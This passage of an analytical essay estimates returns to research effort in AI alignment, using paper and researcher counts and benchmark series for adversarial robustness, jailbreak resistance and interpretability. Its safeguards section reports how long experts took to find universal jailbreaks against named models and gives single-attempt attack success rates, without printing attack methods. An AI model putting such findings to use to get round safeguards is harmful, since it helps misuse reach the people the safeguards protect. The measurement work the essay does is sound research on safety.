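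Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software: computer vision, which interprets images; reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error; SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true; and linear programming, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. For reinforcement learning, they looked at sample efficiency, which is how few trials the system needs. They measured research effort by the number of different authors who published on each subject.

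| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, so on these estimates doubling the effort would more than double efficiency. That would matter a lot if AI systems were doing the research that improves AI.

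However, the estimates are fragile. Each one combines a single figure for average progress with a very broad initial guess that puts r between 0.03 and 37 with 90 percent probability. The figure for SAT solvers comes from a statement in one paper's abstract that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues therefore assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

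Counting authors also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the number of authors, total effort did too, and the true r is lower than estimated. This is a particular concern for computer vision and reinforcement learning, which depend on large experiments. The Stockfish estimate is based on more data and is the lowest of the five.

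### Whether percentage growth is the right standard

Some critics accept the data but object to the definition of research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the findings, counts 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s. These made chips about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. The commentary treats it as unsurprising that this would take 25 times as many researchers. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding over a million times as much density as before.

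The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes the same point with a sales team. In one year, five salespeople sell $1 million each and the company's revenue doubles. The next year, ten salespeople also sell $1 million each and revenue doubles again. If "sales productivity" meant percentage growth per salesperson, it would have halved, even though each person sold the same amount.

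Bloom and colleagues largely concede this, writing that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They used percentage growth because they needed it to test Romer's model. According to the essay, harder-to-find ideas alone also don't explain a slowdown, because research effort can grow to compensate, as it did for chips.

The right measure for alignment depends on whether the research has to keep up with a growing threat. If attackers' resources double every year, safeguards must become twice as hard to break every year to give the same protection, so percentage growth is the relevant measure. If researchers have a fixed list of problems to solve once, the number of problems solved per researcher is more useful. By that measure, a field like chips would have increasing returns.

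### Whether ideas or their effects have become scarcer

*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) objects that Bloom and colleagues treat research as having an immediate and permanent effect. In agriculture, new knowledge takes years to reach farms and eventually becomes obsolete. Of the two standard models of this process, one follows the effects of research over 35 years and the other over 50. A constant research budget eventually produces no growth in such models, as in the Jones law with a loss term.

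Alston and Pardey agree that growth per unit of research effort has fallen sharply, by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005 in their own series for the US economy. But they deny that this means researchers have become less productive, because a field can need ever more research to keep growing at the same rate even if each project adds as much knowledge as before. A funder would still have to plan for diminishing returns to extra effort if each 1 percent increase in knowledge raised output by less than 1 percent.

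Their best evidence comes from wheat. The number of wheat-breeding scientists in the United States has fluctuated around 200 since the 1970s. There were 20 to 30 new varieties a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Relative to the stock of past research, the output of new varieties has held steady or risen since the early 1990s. Yet wheat yields have grown only linearly, so their percentage growth has slowed.

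Part of the explanation is that pests, diseases and the climate keep changing, so breeders need new varieties just to keep yields from falling. The average age of the varieties in use fell from 16 years in 1960 to about 9 in 2019. Counting varieties has the same weakness as counting papers, though, because a new variety may be only slightly better than the one it replaces.

A similar disagreement exists about companies. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag et al., 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and firms with more patent growth still had faster labour productivity growth. But growth not explained by patents declined. This suggests that firms still produce ideas at the old rate and that something else is slowing growth.

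Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes an earlier version of this work, from April 2025. In that version, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, though the data varied too much to be sure of any increase. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar of research spending had tripled, where a breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The article blames markets in which the most productive firms no longer gain customers as easily as they once did.

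Patents are an imperfect measure too. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. The breakthrough measure partly addresses the worry that newer patents are trivial, but it still depends on what firms choose to patent.

Alignment research could have a similar gap between discovery and use, since no leading laboratory is known to use scalable oversight protocols in production. Anyone who judged the field only by the safety of released products might blame researchers for developers' delay in adopting their methods.

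### A starting guess for alignment

Among fields with measured returns, crop protection is probably the closest match for alignment work on safeguards and adversarial robustness, because attackers adapt to defences much as pests do. Estimates of r for corn, soybeans and wheat are between 0.22 and 0.27 when crop protection is included. Returns for safeguards could be even lower, because attackers can adapt within days, while pests take years.

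Alignment training looks more like software when researchers can score the results automatically, for example by counting how often a model follows an instruction. Stockfish developers also test many small changes against a clear measure. This similarity suggests an r of about 0.8, or perhaps 1.5 if the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are right. The comparison is much weaker for scalable oversight, where reliable scoring is the unsolved problem.

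Like medical research, interpretability studies complicated systems that nobody designed in detail. The medical data give no usable value of r, but the cancer figures suggest that returns might rise for a decade before they fall. Evaluations, like medicine, depend on careful trials, although a trial of a model can take hours instead of years. Agent foundations has no close match among these fields. Work on SAT solvers also depends on mathematical ideas, but researchers can tell whether a solver is better as soon as they run it.

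A reasonable starting range for r is therefore about 0.25 to 1.5, and values below 1 seem more likely. The estimates above 1 are based on the least data and probably leave out some of the effort. Chips are a poor guide to the upper end because the whole industry could aim at one measurable target and their r comes from simple division.

Even this range is too wide to answer most practical questions. Over a long enough period, doubling the effort would multiply progress by 1.2 at the bottom of the range and by 2.8 at the top. A tenfold increase, which automation might bring, would multiply it by 1.8 at the bottom and by 32 at the top.

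The range also depends on the units of progress, which alignment researchers have not agreed on. If transistors become half as wide and half as long, four times as many fit in the same area, so an r of 5 for the number of transistors corresponds to an r of 2.5 for their width.

Bloom and colleagues considered many cases and kept only those where they could match a measure of progress with the research behind it, so the measured fields are not a random sample. They excluded the falling price of light, for example, because it depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all the relevant research. They would probably have excluded alignment for the same reason, since it draws on general machine learning research.

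## Publication and researcher counts, in science at large and in alignment

Papers and people are the easiest parts of research to count, and alignment has several years of figures for both. Researchers who study science also use citations to judge how much each new paper changes its field. If extra papers change their fields less and less, that would be a sign of diminishing returns.

### Disruptive papers

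In January 2023 the social scientists Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Analysis of millions of papers and patents*, they used more than 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They scored each one with the CD index, which depends on what later papers cite:

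CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- F is the number of papers in the next five years that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the score is 0.4. A score near 1 means that later researchers have stopped citing the older work, presumably because the new paper replaced it. A score near −1 means that they cite the new paper together with the older work, as one more step in the same line of research.

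A paper with no recorded references always has a B and an R of zero, so a single citation gives it a perfect score. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reported about 970,000 papers with perfect scores in the original data. A software bug had left them out of the published histograms, but they still counted towards the averages. In a similar open database, 97 percent of the papers with perfect scores had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues opened 100 of these and found that 93 had references the database had missed. Such gaps were more common in older records, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

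Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' own database was faulty. A fifth of the entries they could check were not research, including obituaries and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss, works that would not normally cite anything. After removing every paper without references, Park and colleagues still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their own data, the CD index fell by 0.082, slightly less than the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

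*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had changed their title to say that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), where most of the critics work, says there is no convincing evidence that research has become less groundbreaking, but that the correction does not show the opposite either. Missing references probably explain much of the original decline, though a smaller decline seems to remain.

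Even the smaller decline may not reflect a lack of breakthroughs. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes work by Alexander Petersen and colleagues on "citation inflation". As the literature grows, there is more to cite, which lowers the average score even if research stays the same. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a study by Jens Newig and others, who argue that high scores in the social sciences usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and researchers ignoring work in other subfields.

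An average score is also a poor measure of marginal returns. If a field publishes ten times as many papers and the share that are breakthroughs halves, it still makes five times as many breakthroughs. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

### Large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) comes closer to measuring marginal returns. It analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many. The first two rows below give its estimates of the share of papers that were disruptive, and the other two convert these shares into numbers of papers.

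| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the top 5 percent for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Share with a score above zero | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Number in the top 5 percent | 88 | 360 | 600 |
| Number with a score above zero | 490 | 2,700 | 13,000 |

A field that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year gains 272 highly disruptive papers, or about 1 for every 33 extra papers. Growing from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 240, or 1 for every 375. If the number of papers measured effort and the number of highly disruptive papers measured progress, the duplication exponent λ would be about 0.6 for the first step and 0.2 for the second.

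The formula may cause part of this steep fall. In a large field, many papers cite the same references without citing the paper in question, so R is large and pulls the score towards zero. Whether a score is above zero depends only on F and B, so counting the papers that score above zero avoids this problem. By that count, a tenfold increase in papers gives about five times as many disruptive ones, and λ is about 0.7. Missing references in older records could still inflate the figures for small fields.

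Chu and Evans think the cause is limited attention. Readers who cannot keep up fall back on papers they already know, and authors learn to present their work as an extension of those papers. When many new ideas arrive at once, they also compete with each other, so none spreads through the whole field. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers therefore becomes more stable as the field grows. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

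In this kind of crowding, unlike duplicated work, researchers may have good ideas that nobody notices. Hiring more researchers would make it worse, while better ways of filtering papers could help. But large fields also tend to be old. Chu and Evans find that size has an effect beyond that of time, although they cannot rule out other causes.

### Counts of alignment researchers and papers

The best-known headcounts put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* produced the second figure by finding organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimating staff numbers from their websites. The two figures come from separate lists, so a more thorough search may explain some of the increase. A curve fitted to the newer list alone gives growth of 21 percent a year, or 1.8-fold over three years.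 That list omits many Chinese groups, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that it counts 10 people at the centre when the true figure is nearer 18.

A study published in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. The model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. AI safety here means work on frontier models and misalignment. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subareas and scored how central safety was to the paper.

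| Year | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, as part of an argument that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. The count rose from 34 safety papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4 percent of all papers.

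Silva also had a second AI model repeat the classification on a sample. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper dealt with safety or ethics at all. They agreed less on whether the topic was central to the paper (κ = 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The rapid growth is therefore probably real, but the totals are rough. Both counts also relied mainly on DeepSeek models, so they could share some errors.

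A broader definition makes the field look much larger and its growth slower. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, or 7,500 a year on average. Annual output grew about fourfold over those five years, compared with 11-fold at the three conferences from 2019 to 2023.

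Alignment is near either the 1,000-paper or the 10,000-paper column in Chu and Evans's data, depending on the definition of the field. The smaller figure would suggest that readers' limited attention has not been much of a problem for the field so far. But alignment papers also compete for readers with the rest of machine learning, which is far larger.

### Papers per researcher

Conference papers per counted researcher rose almost eightfold, from 0.16 in 2022 to 1.24 in 2025, but this ratio does not measure productivity. If paper counts measured progress, a 15-fold rise in output from a doubling of effort would imply a returns parameter r of about 4, close to the figure for computer chips.

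Its main defect is that the people in the headcount did not write most of the papers. The conference count includes a full-text search for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. The search found such a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers elsewhere, many of whom would not appear in a list of safety organisations.

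Suppose half of the papers in 2022 had a link, and 16 percent of those in 2025 did. The number of linked papers would then have risen from 24 to about 117. Since staff doubled, output per person would be 2.4 times as high, rather than eight times. If all 48 papers in 2022 had a link, it would be only 1.2 times as high. Both figures are illustrations, because the shares are guesses.

The conferences accepted 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the share of safety papers rose about sixfold while their number rose 15-fold. Much safety research appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts, so the count would also rise if researchers submitted more of this work to conferences without doing more research.

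Classification rules can also increase the count of safety papers. Under Silva's rules, a paper on adversarial robustness counts as safety if it is about language models or agents, but as general reliability if it is about narrow image models. A researcher who switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots therefore adds a safety paper without doing more work. Some of the increase since 2022 probably reflects the spread of language models through machine learning.

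Even an accurate figure for papers per researcher would not show how much progress each person made. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers and judges that most were not substantive. It attributes this to academic careers, which reward novelty and citations more than reductions in risk. This is one newcomer's impression, but other evidence also suggests that many papers test methods in ways that reveal little about real-world safety. Silva finds that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics and fewer than 1 percent use evidence from deployed systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sampled alignment papers from several subareas and found that none of those on interpretability or on training with human feedback tested how a method performs in the worst case.

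People disagree about how much to value work done outside the dedicated organisations. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that research by people with other aims would seldom help with the core problems, and guessed that people linked to the effective altruism movement did about 70 percent of the work by value. If the same were true of the 150 linked papers from 2026, each would be worth about 12 times as much as one of the other 804. Most of the recent growth in papers would then have added little value.

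### Citations and novelty in alignment

No study appears to have measured disruption or novelty across the whole alignment literature. The usual CD index is calculated from five years of later citations, so it can't yet be used for most of the safety papers in the three-conference count, 91 percent of which appeared in 2024 or later. Park and colleagues mention several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. This fits the idea that returns can rise early in a field's life, but those studies did not examine alignment separately.

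ETO finds that the average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This shows that other researchers pay attention to safety work, although it could also mean that the topic is fashionable. Citations are harder to use for comparing old and new contributors, because recent articles have had less time to collect them. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, gives 48 citations per article for the United States, where output grew by 66 percent, and 13 for India, where it grew by 1,481 percent. Most of India's articles must be recent, so its lower figure does not establish that the newest effort adds the least.

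The most detailed citation evidence is about reward models, which score a language model's answers during alignment training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) finds that 62 percent of the citations in papers on reward models go to work less than two years old. In the older and closely related literature on evaluation metrics, the figure is 47 percent. Reward modelling doesn't have the fixed set of highly cited papers that Chu and Evans describe in large fields.

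*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* treats rapid turnover as a sign that researchers are overlooking lessons from before language models became popular. If they rediscover what people in a neighbouring field already knew, they duplicate some work, and a count of new papers would record the duplicated work as growth.

### Crowded and thin subareas

The two conference counts show broadly similar distributions of papers across topics. The next table combines adversarial robustness with red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) because the two counts divide papers between these topics differently.

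| Subarea | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 584 | 549 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
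| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |

The first three rows account for 73 percent of safety papers in one count and 78 percent in the other. Almost no papers cover control, the attempt to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, or model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Companies have a similar focus. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that their safety papers concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation, with little on AI agents or on risks that appear after release.

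Interpretability has 73 times as many papers as control in the three-conference count. If returns were logarithmic and the two subareas were equally important and difficult, the next paper on control would be worth 73 papers on interpretability.

Measured by staff, the ratio of interpretability to control is 11 instead of 73. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 122 people at interpretability organisations and 11 at control organisations. These figures are also rough, because the analysis gives each organisation a single category. For example, it classes all 40 Anthropic staff in its count as interpretability staff.

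A funder who relied on conference papers would greatly overestimate how neglected work on evaluations is. The three organisations listed under evaluations, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, have about 100 people between them, which makes this one of the best-staffed parts of the field. Yet the three conferences have published only 55 papers on dangerous capabilities in eight years. Evaluators often publish reports instead, and they may keep the most sensitive findings private.

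A subarea can also be small because researchers have tried it and found little they could do. Agent foundations may have few papers because its problems are very hard, in which case one more person might achieve nothing for years. A group below critical mass may also gain little from a single hire. Conversely, interpretability may be crowded because it has been productive, much as chip research attracted increasing effort while its returns stayed high.

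Work in one subarea can also help another. A better method for reading a model's internals might help people who monitor models or look for deception, but both counts would record it only under interpretability. Some of the subareas with few papers may therefore be getting more effective effort than those papers represent.

The three-conference study recommends improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, rather than only adding papers and people. This recommendation has some force because about 800 of the 2026 papers had no known link to a safety organisation or funder. A tenth of the effort behind those papers, if spent on the least-studied subjects (control, scheming and model organisms), might have produced 80 papers in one year. The three conferences have published 48 papers on those subjects in the past eight years.

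## Benchmark records of progress in alignment subareas

Paper counts measure effort better than they measure results. Estimating returns also requires a series of results, usually from running the same benchmark (a shared test) on the best methods of each year. Most alignment benchmarks are too new, or change too often, to provide such a series. Adversarial robustness has the longest one, with scores going back to 2018 and a running list of the papers written since.

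### Adversarial robustness

In the most popular version of the problem, a classifier must sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. An attacker may change each colour value in a photograph by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People hardly notice such a change, but it cuts an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 95 percent to zero. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the percentage of photographs they still label correctly under attack. Almost all the leading entries use adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered photographs.

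The next table gives the best robust accuracy published by the end of each year. The last column covers only entries that use the 2018 record holder's network design and no training images beyond the standard set.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Best with the 2018 network and no added images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 56.9% |
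| 2022 | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 58.0% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 58.0% |
| 2025 to April 2026 | no entries | no entries |

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. In a reading guide he last updated in November 2019, he wrote that the list had more than 1,000 papers (Carlini, 2018). It had 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list with an automatic classifier, which had found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

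The list therefore doubled at most 3.8 times between late 2019 and September 2025. The best robust accuracy rose by 14.2 points over the same period, or at least 3.75 points per doubling. The gain per doubling is probably a little higher, because the current record dates from July 2024, when the list was shorter. Waseda's continuation grows by about 244 papers a month. If Carlini's list grew at that pace in its last year, it had about 10,300 entries in July 2024. It would then have doubled 3.4 times from 1,000, which gives 4.2 points per doubling.

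Estimating the returns parameter r requires a measure that can keep growing, such as the average number of attacked photographs per mistake. This average rose 54 percent, from 2.5 in 2019 to 3.8 in 2024, while the list grew tenfold, which gives an r of about 0.19.

The highest achievable score may be well below 100 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, estimated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that accuracy will level off near 90 percent however large the models become. They also showed people the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated a limit near 90 percent for human accuracy too. The attack sometimes changes a photograph so much that its original label no longer fits. The gap between the record and 90 percent shrank from 30.5 points to 16.3, and on that measure r is about 0.27.

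These values are close to the 0.22 to 0.27 for corn, soybeans and wheat when crop protection is included. The agreement is partly luck, because the list is a crude measure of effort. Waseda University includes papers from August 2026 on traffic signs, malware detectors, robots and chatbot jailbreaks, few of which could help improve a RobustBench score. If the number of papers on the leaderboard's task grew only fivefold between 2019 and 2024, r would be between 0.27 and 0.39.

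Many papers that did propose defences added nothing. Carlini recalls that he and two colleagues examined the defences at a leading conference in 2018 and found that the vast majority did not improve robustness. These defences only made the usual attacks harder to run, and slightly modified attacks still worked. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later broke another 13 published defences, even though their inventors had tried to test each one against attacks designed for it. A constant share of useless papers would not change the number of doublings or r. But evaluation has improved since then, so the share has probably fallen. Useful effort would then have grown faster than the list, and the true r would be lower.

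The count of papers also leaves out computing power and data, which account for much of the recent progress. With the 2018 network and no added images, researchers gained 14 points by 2022. The best 2024 entry under the same limits scores 57.3 percent, slightly below the 2022 record for such entries. The overall record kept rising because developers trained larger networks on synthetic images made with image generators. In 2021, a network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 66.1 percent. Two years later, a network of the same design reached 70.7 percent with only 50 million images from a better generator. The 2024 record took a larger network and 300 million images.

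New training methods have added much less. In 2024, one team changed the formula minimised during training and scored 67.7 percent. The previous year's best result, which used the same network design and number of synthetic images, was 67.3 percent. This is fairly good evidence of depletion in one narrow line of research. A funder who looked only at the overall record would miss it, because larger models and better data raised that record.

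### Why a record goes flat

The leaderboard record rose by only 0.7 points in the two years to the end of 2022. It then rose by 4.5 points in one year, mostly because people outside the field had built better image generators. A flat record can therefore mean that researchers have run out of their own ideas, even though advances from outside the field could still raise it.

It can also mean that the benchmark is saturated, so the best entries have no room left to improve. This benchmark is not yet saturated, since the record is 16 points below the estimated ceiling. On a harder RobustBench leaderboard with 100 classes of photographs, the record is only 42.7 percent and dates from 2023. Saturation is easy to check, because a harder test will again separate good methods from mediocre ones.

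A flat record may also mean that the problem is getting harder. RobustBench fixes how much an attacker may change an input, but attacks within that limit have improved. One 2024 entry scored 75.3 percent against the standard set of attacks, which would have been a record, but 73.1 percent against a stronger set. Another defence fell from 18.5 percent to 7.4 percent. Researchers can detect this by running an old defence against the new attacks. If the old defence scored 60 percent before and now scores 50, while a new defence scores 60 against the same new attacks, the field has gained 10 points even though the published record has not moved.

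None of these explanations is needed for the years since 2024, because the leaderboard has no entries from between July 2024 and April 2026. Researchers seem to have stopped submitting, perhaps because they became more interested in language models. The list of papers probably grew by about another 0.6 doublings in that period, which at the earlier rate would have brought about 2.5 points.

### Safeguards

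For safeguards, the most useful measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In UK AISI's tests, this time rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes on one model to more than 7 hours on another. The faster jailbreak only required finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability, while the slower one required developing a new attack. Later results are harder to compare because they cover other kinds of misuse.

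| Target of the attack | Period | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, first model | 2024–2025 | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, model released six months later | 2024–2025 | over 7 hours |
| Biological misuse, a single model | by December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests, the same model | by December 2025 | about 10 minutes |
| Cyber misuse, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 6 hours |

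The fall from 7 hours to 6 does not mean that defences got worse, since cyber misuse is harder to block than biological misuse. Many legitimate programmers make requests that resemble an attacker's. The jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

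No developer has published what it spent on these defences, so nobody can calculate the gain per doubling of effort. The best available evidence is a comparison of two kinds of misuse on a single model, where the jailbreak for biological misuse took 30 times as long as the other. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) attributes this difference to engineering investment. Differences in general capability cannot explain it, because the model is the same. If the developer spent 30 times as much on biological misuse as on other harms, r is 1. If it spent 10 times as much, r is about 1.5, and if 100 times as much, about 0.7.

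All three values are above the estimates for image classifiers. This may be partly because developers started with a category that has few legitimate uses and is therefore easier to defend. The early hours may also be the easiest to gain, because a developer that has done nothing can improve a lot by copying its competitors' defences, whereas a developer at the front has to invent new ones.

Developers differ a great deal in how well their models resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI compared how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's tests. However, UK AISI had found universal cyber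 jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some of them within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced those particular attacks and blocked them before release.

A newer measure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the following rates for three models released in November.

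| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attack success rate of 1.4 percent can still leave a large risk, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate in half, to 0.7 percent, would lower that to about 50 percent. The same improvement would help much more if the developer also banned accounts after a few suspicious attempts.

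Expert time may soon stop being a good measure of how strong safeguards are. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software searches for jailbreaks, an expert can spend less time on an attack even when the safeguards are as strong as before. This is a clear case of a problem that gets harder over time. The attacker's total cost, including both computing and labour, would be a better measure, and FAR.AI's comparison in dollars is a step towards it.

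The series also has gaps. UK AISI has not published a second edition of its trends report, so the figures for biological misuse have no official update. Its tests also depend on developers' cooperation. Paul Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic, for the first time, released a model without giving it to the institute. If developers choose which models to submit, the record could improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to research.

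### Interpretability

Interpretability has more conference papers than any other alignment subarea but no agreed score for measuring progress. The history of its most popular recent method shows how hard it is to define such a score.

Early interpretability researchers studied individual neurons, the small units that together carry out a network's computation. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looked for a better unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite the activity of a network's layer as a sum of "features" from a long list, with only a few active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as a place or a type of programming error.

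Measured by the number of features extracted from a model, progress was extremely fast. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024, they extracted up to 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, which is about 13 doublings in seven months. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 in June 2024, but these missed much of what the network was doing. When OpenAI's researchers replaced the model's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

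Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tested whether the features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity directly, performed almost perfectly. Detectors built on the autoencoder's features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. The team gave the method lower priority, but still thought autoencoders could help researchers discover concepts they had not thought to look for.

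In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) reported a related result, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

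DeepMind dropped autoencoders after comparing their features with a simpler tool on a task that mattered, not because new features had become hard to find. This makes the episode a poor example of depletion, in which researchers would have used up the method's easy results and moved on once more features brought little practical benefit. The number of features was a poor measure of progress all along, and the comparison could have produced the same result a year earlier.

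The return to neurons looks more like a fresh start on an approach that researchers dropped before exhausting it. It may go faster than the first attempt because methods developed for autoencoders, such as labeling features with language models, also work on neurons. In terms of the Jones law, part of the stock of knowledge is no longer useful, but the rest could still make the next discoveries easier.

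The loss lowers the returns on the earlier work. Suppose 100 researcher-years on autoencoders produced 50 findings, and 20 remain useful after the change of method. Research productivity was then 0.2 lasting findings per researcher-year rather than 0.5. If the next 100 researcher-years on neurons produce 30 lasting findings, returns will have risen even though the field appeared to go backwards. Nobody has counted lasting findings this way, and a single change of method is too little data to calculate r.

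### Alignment training

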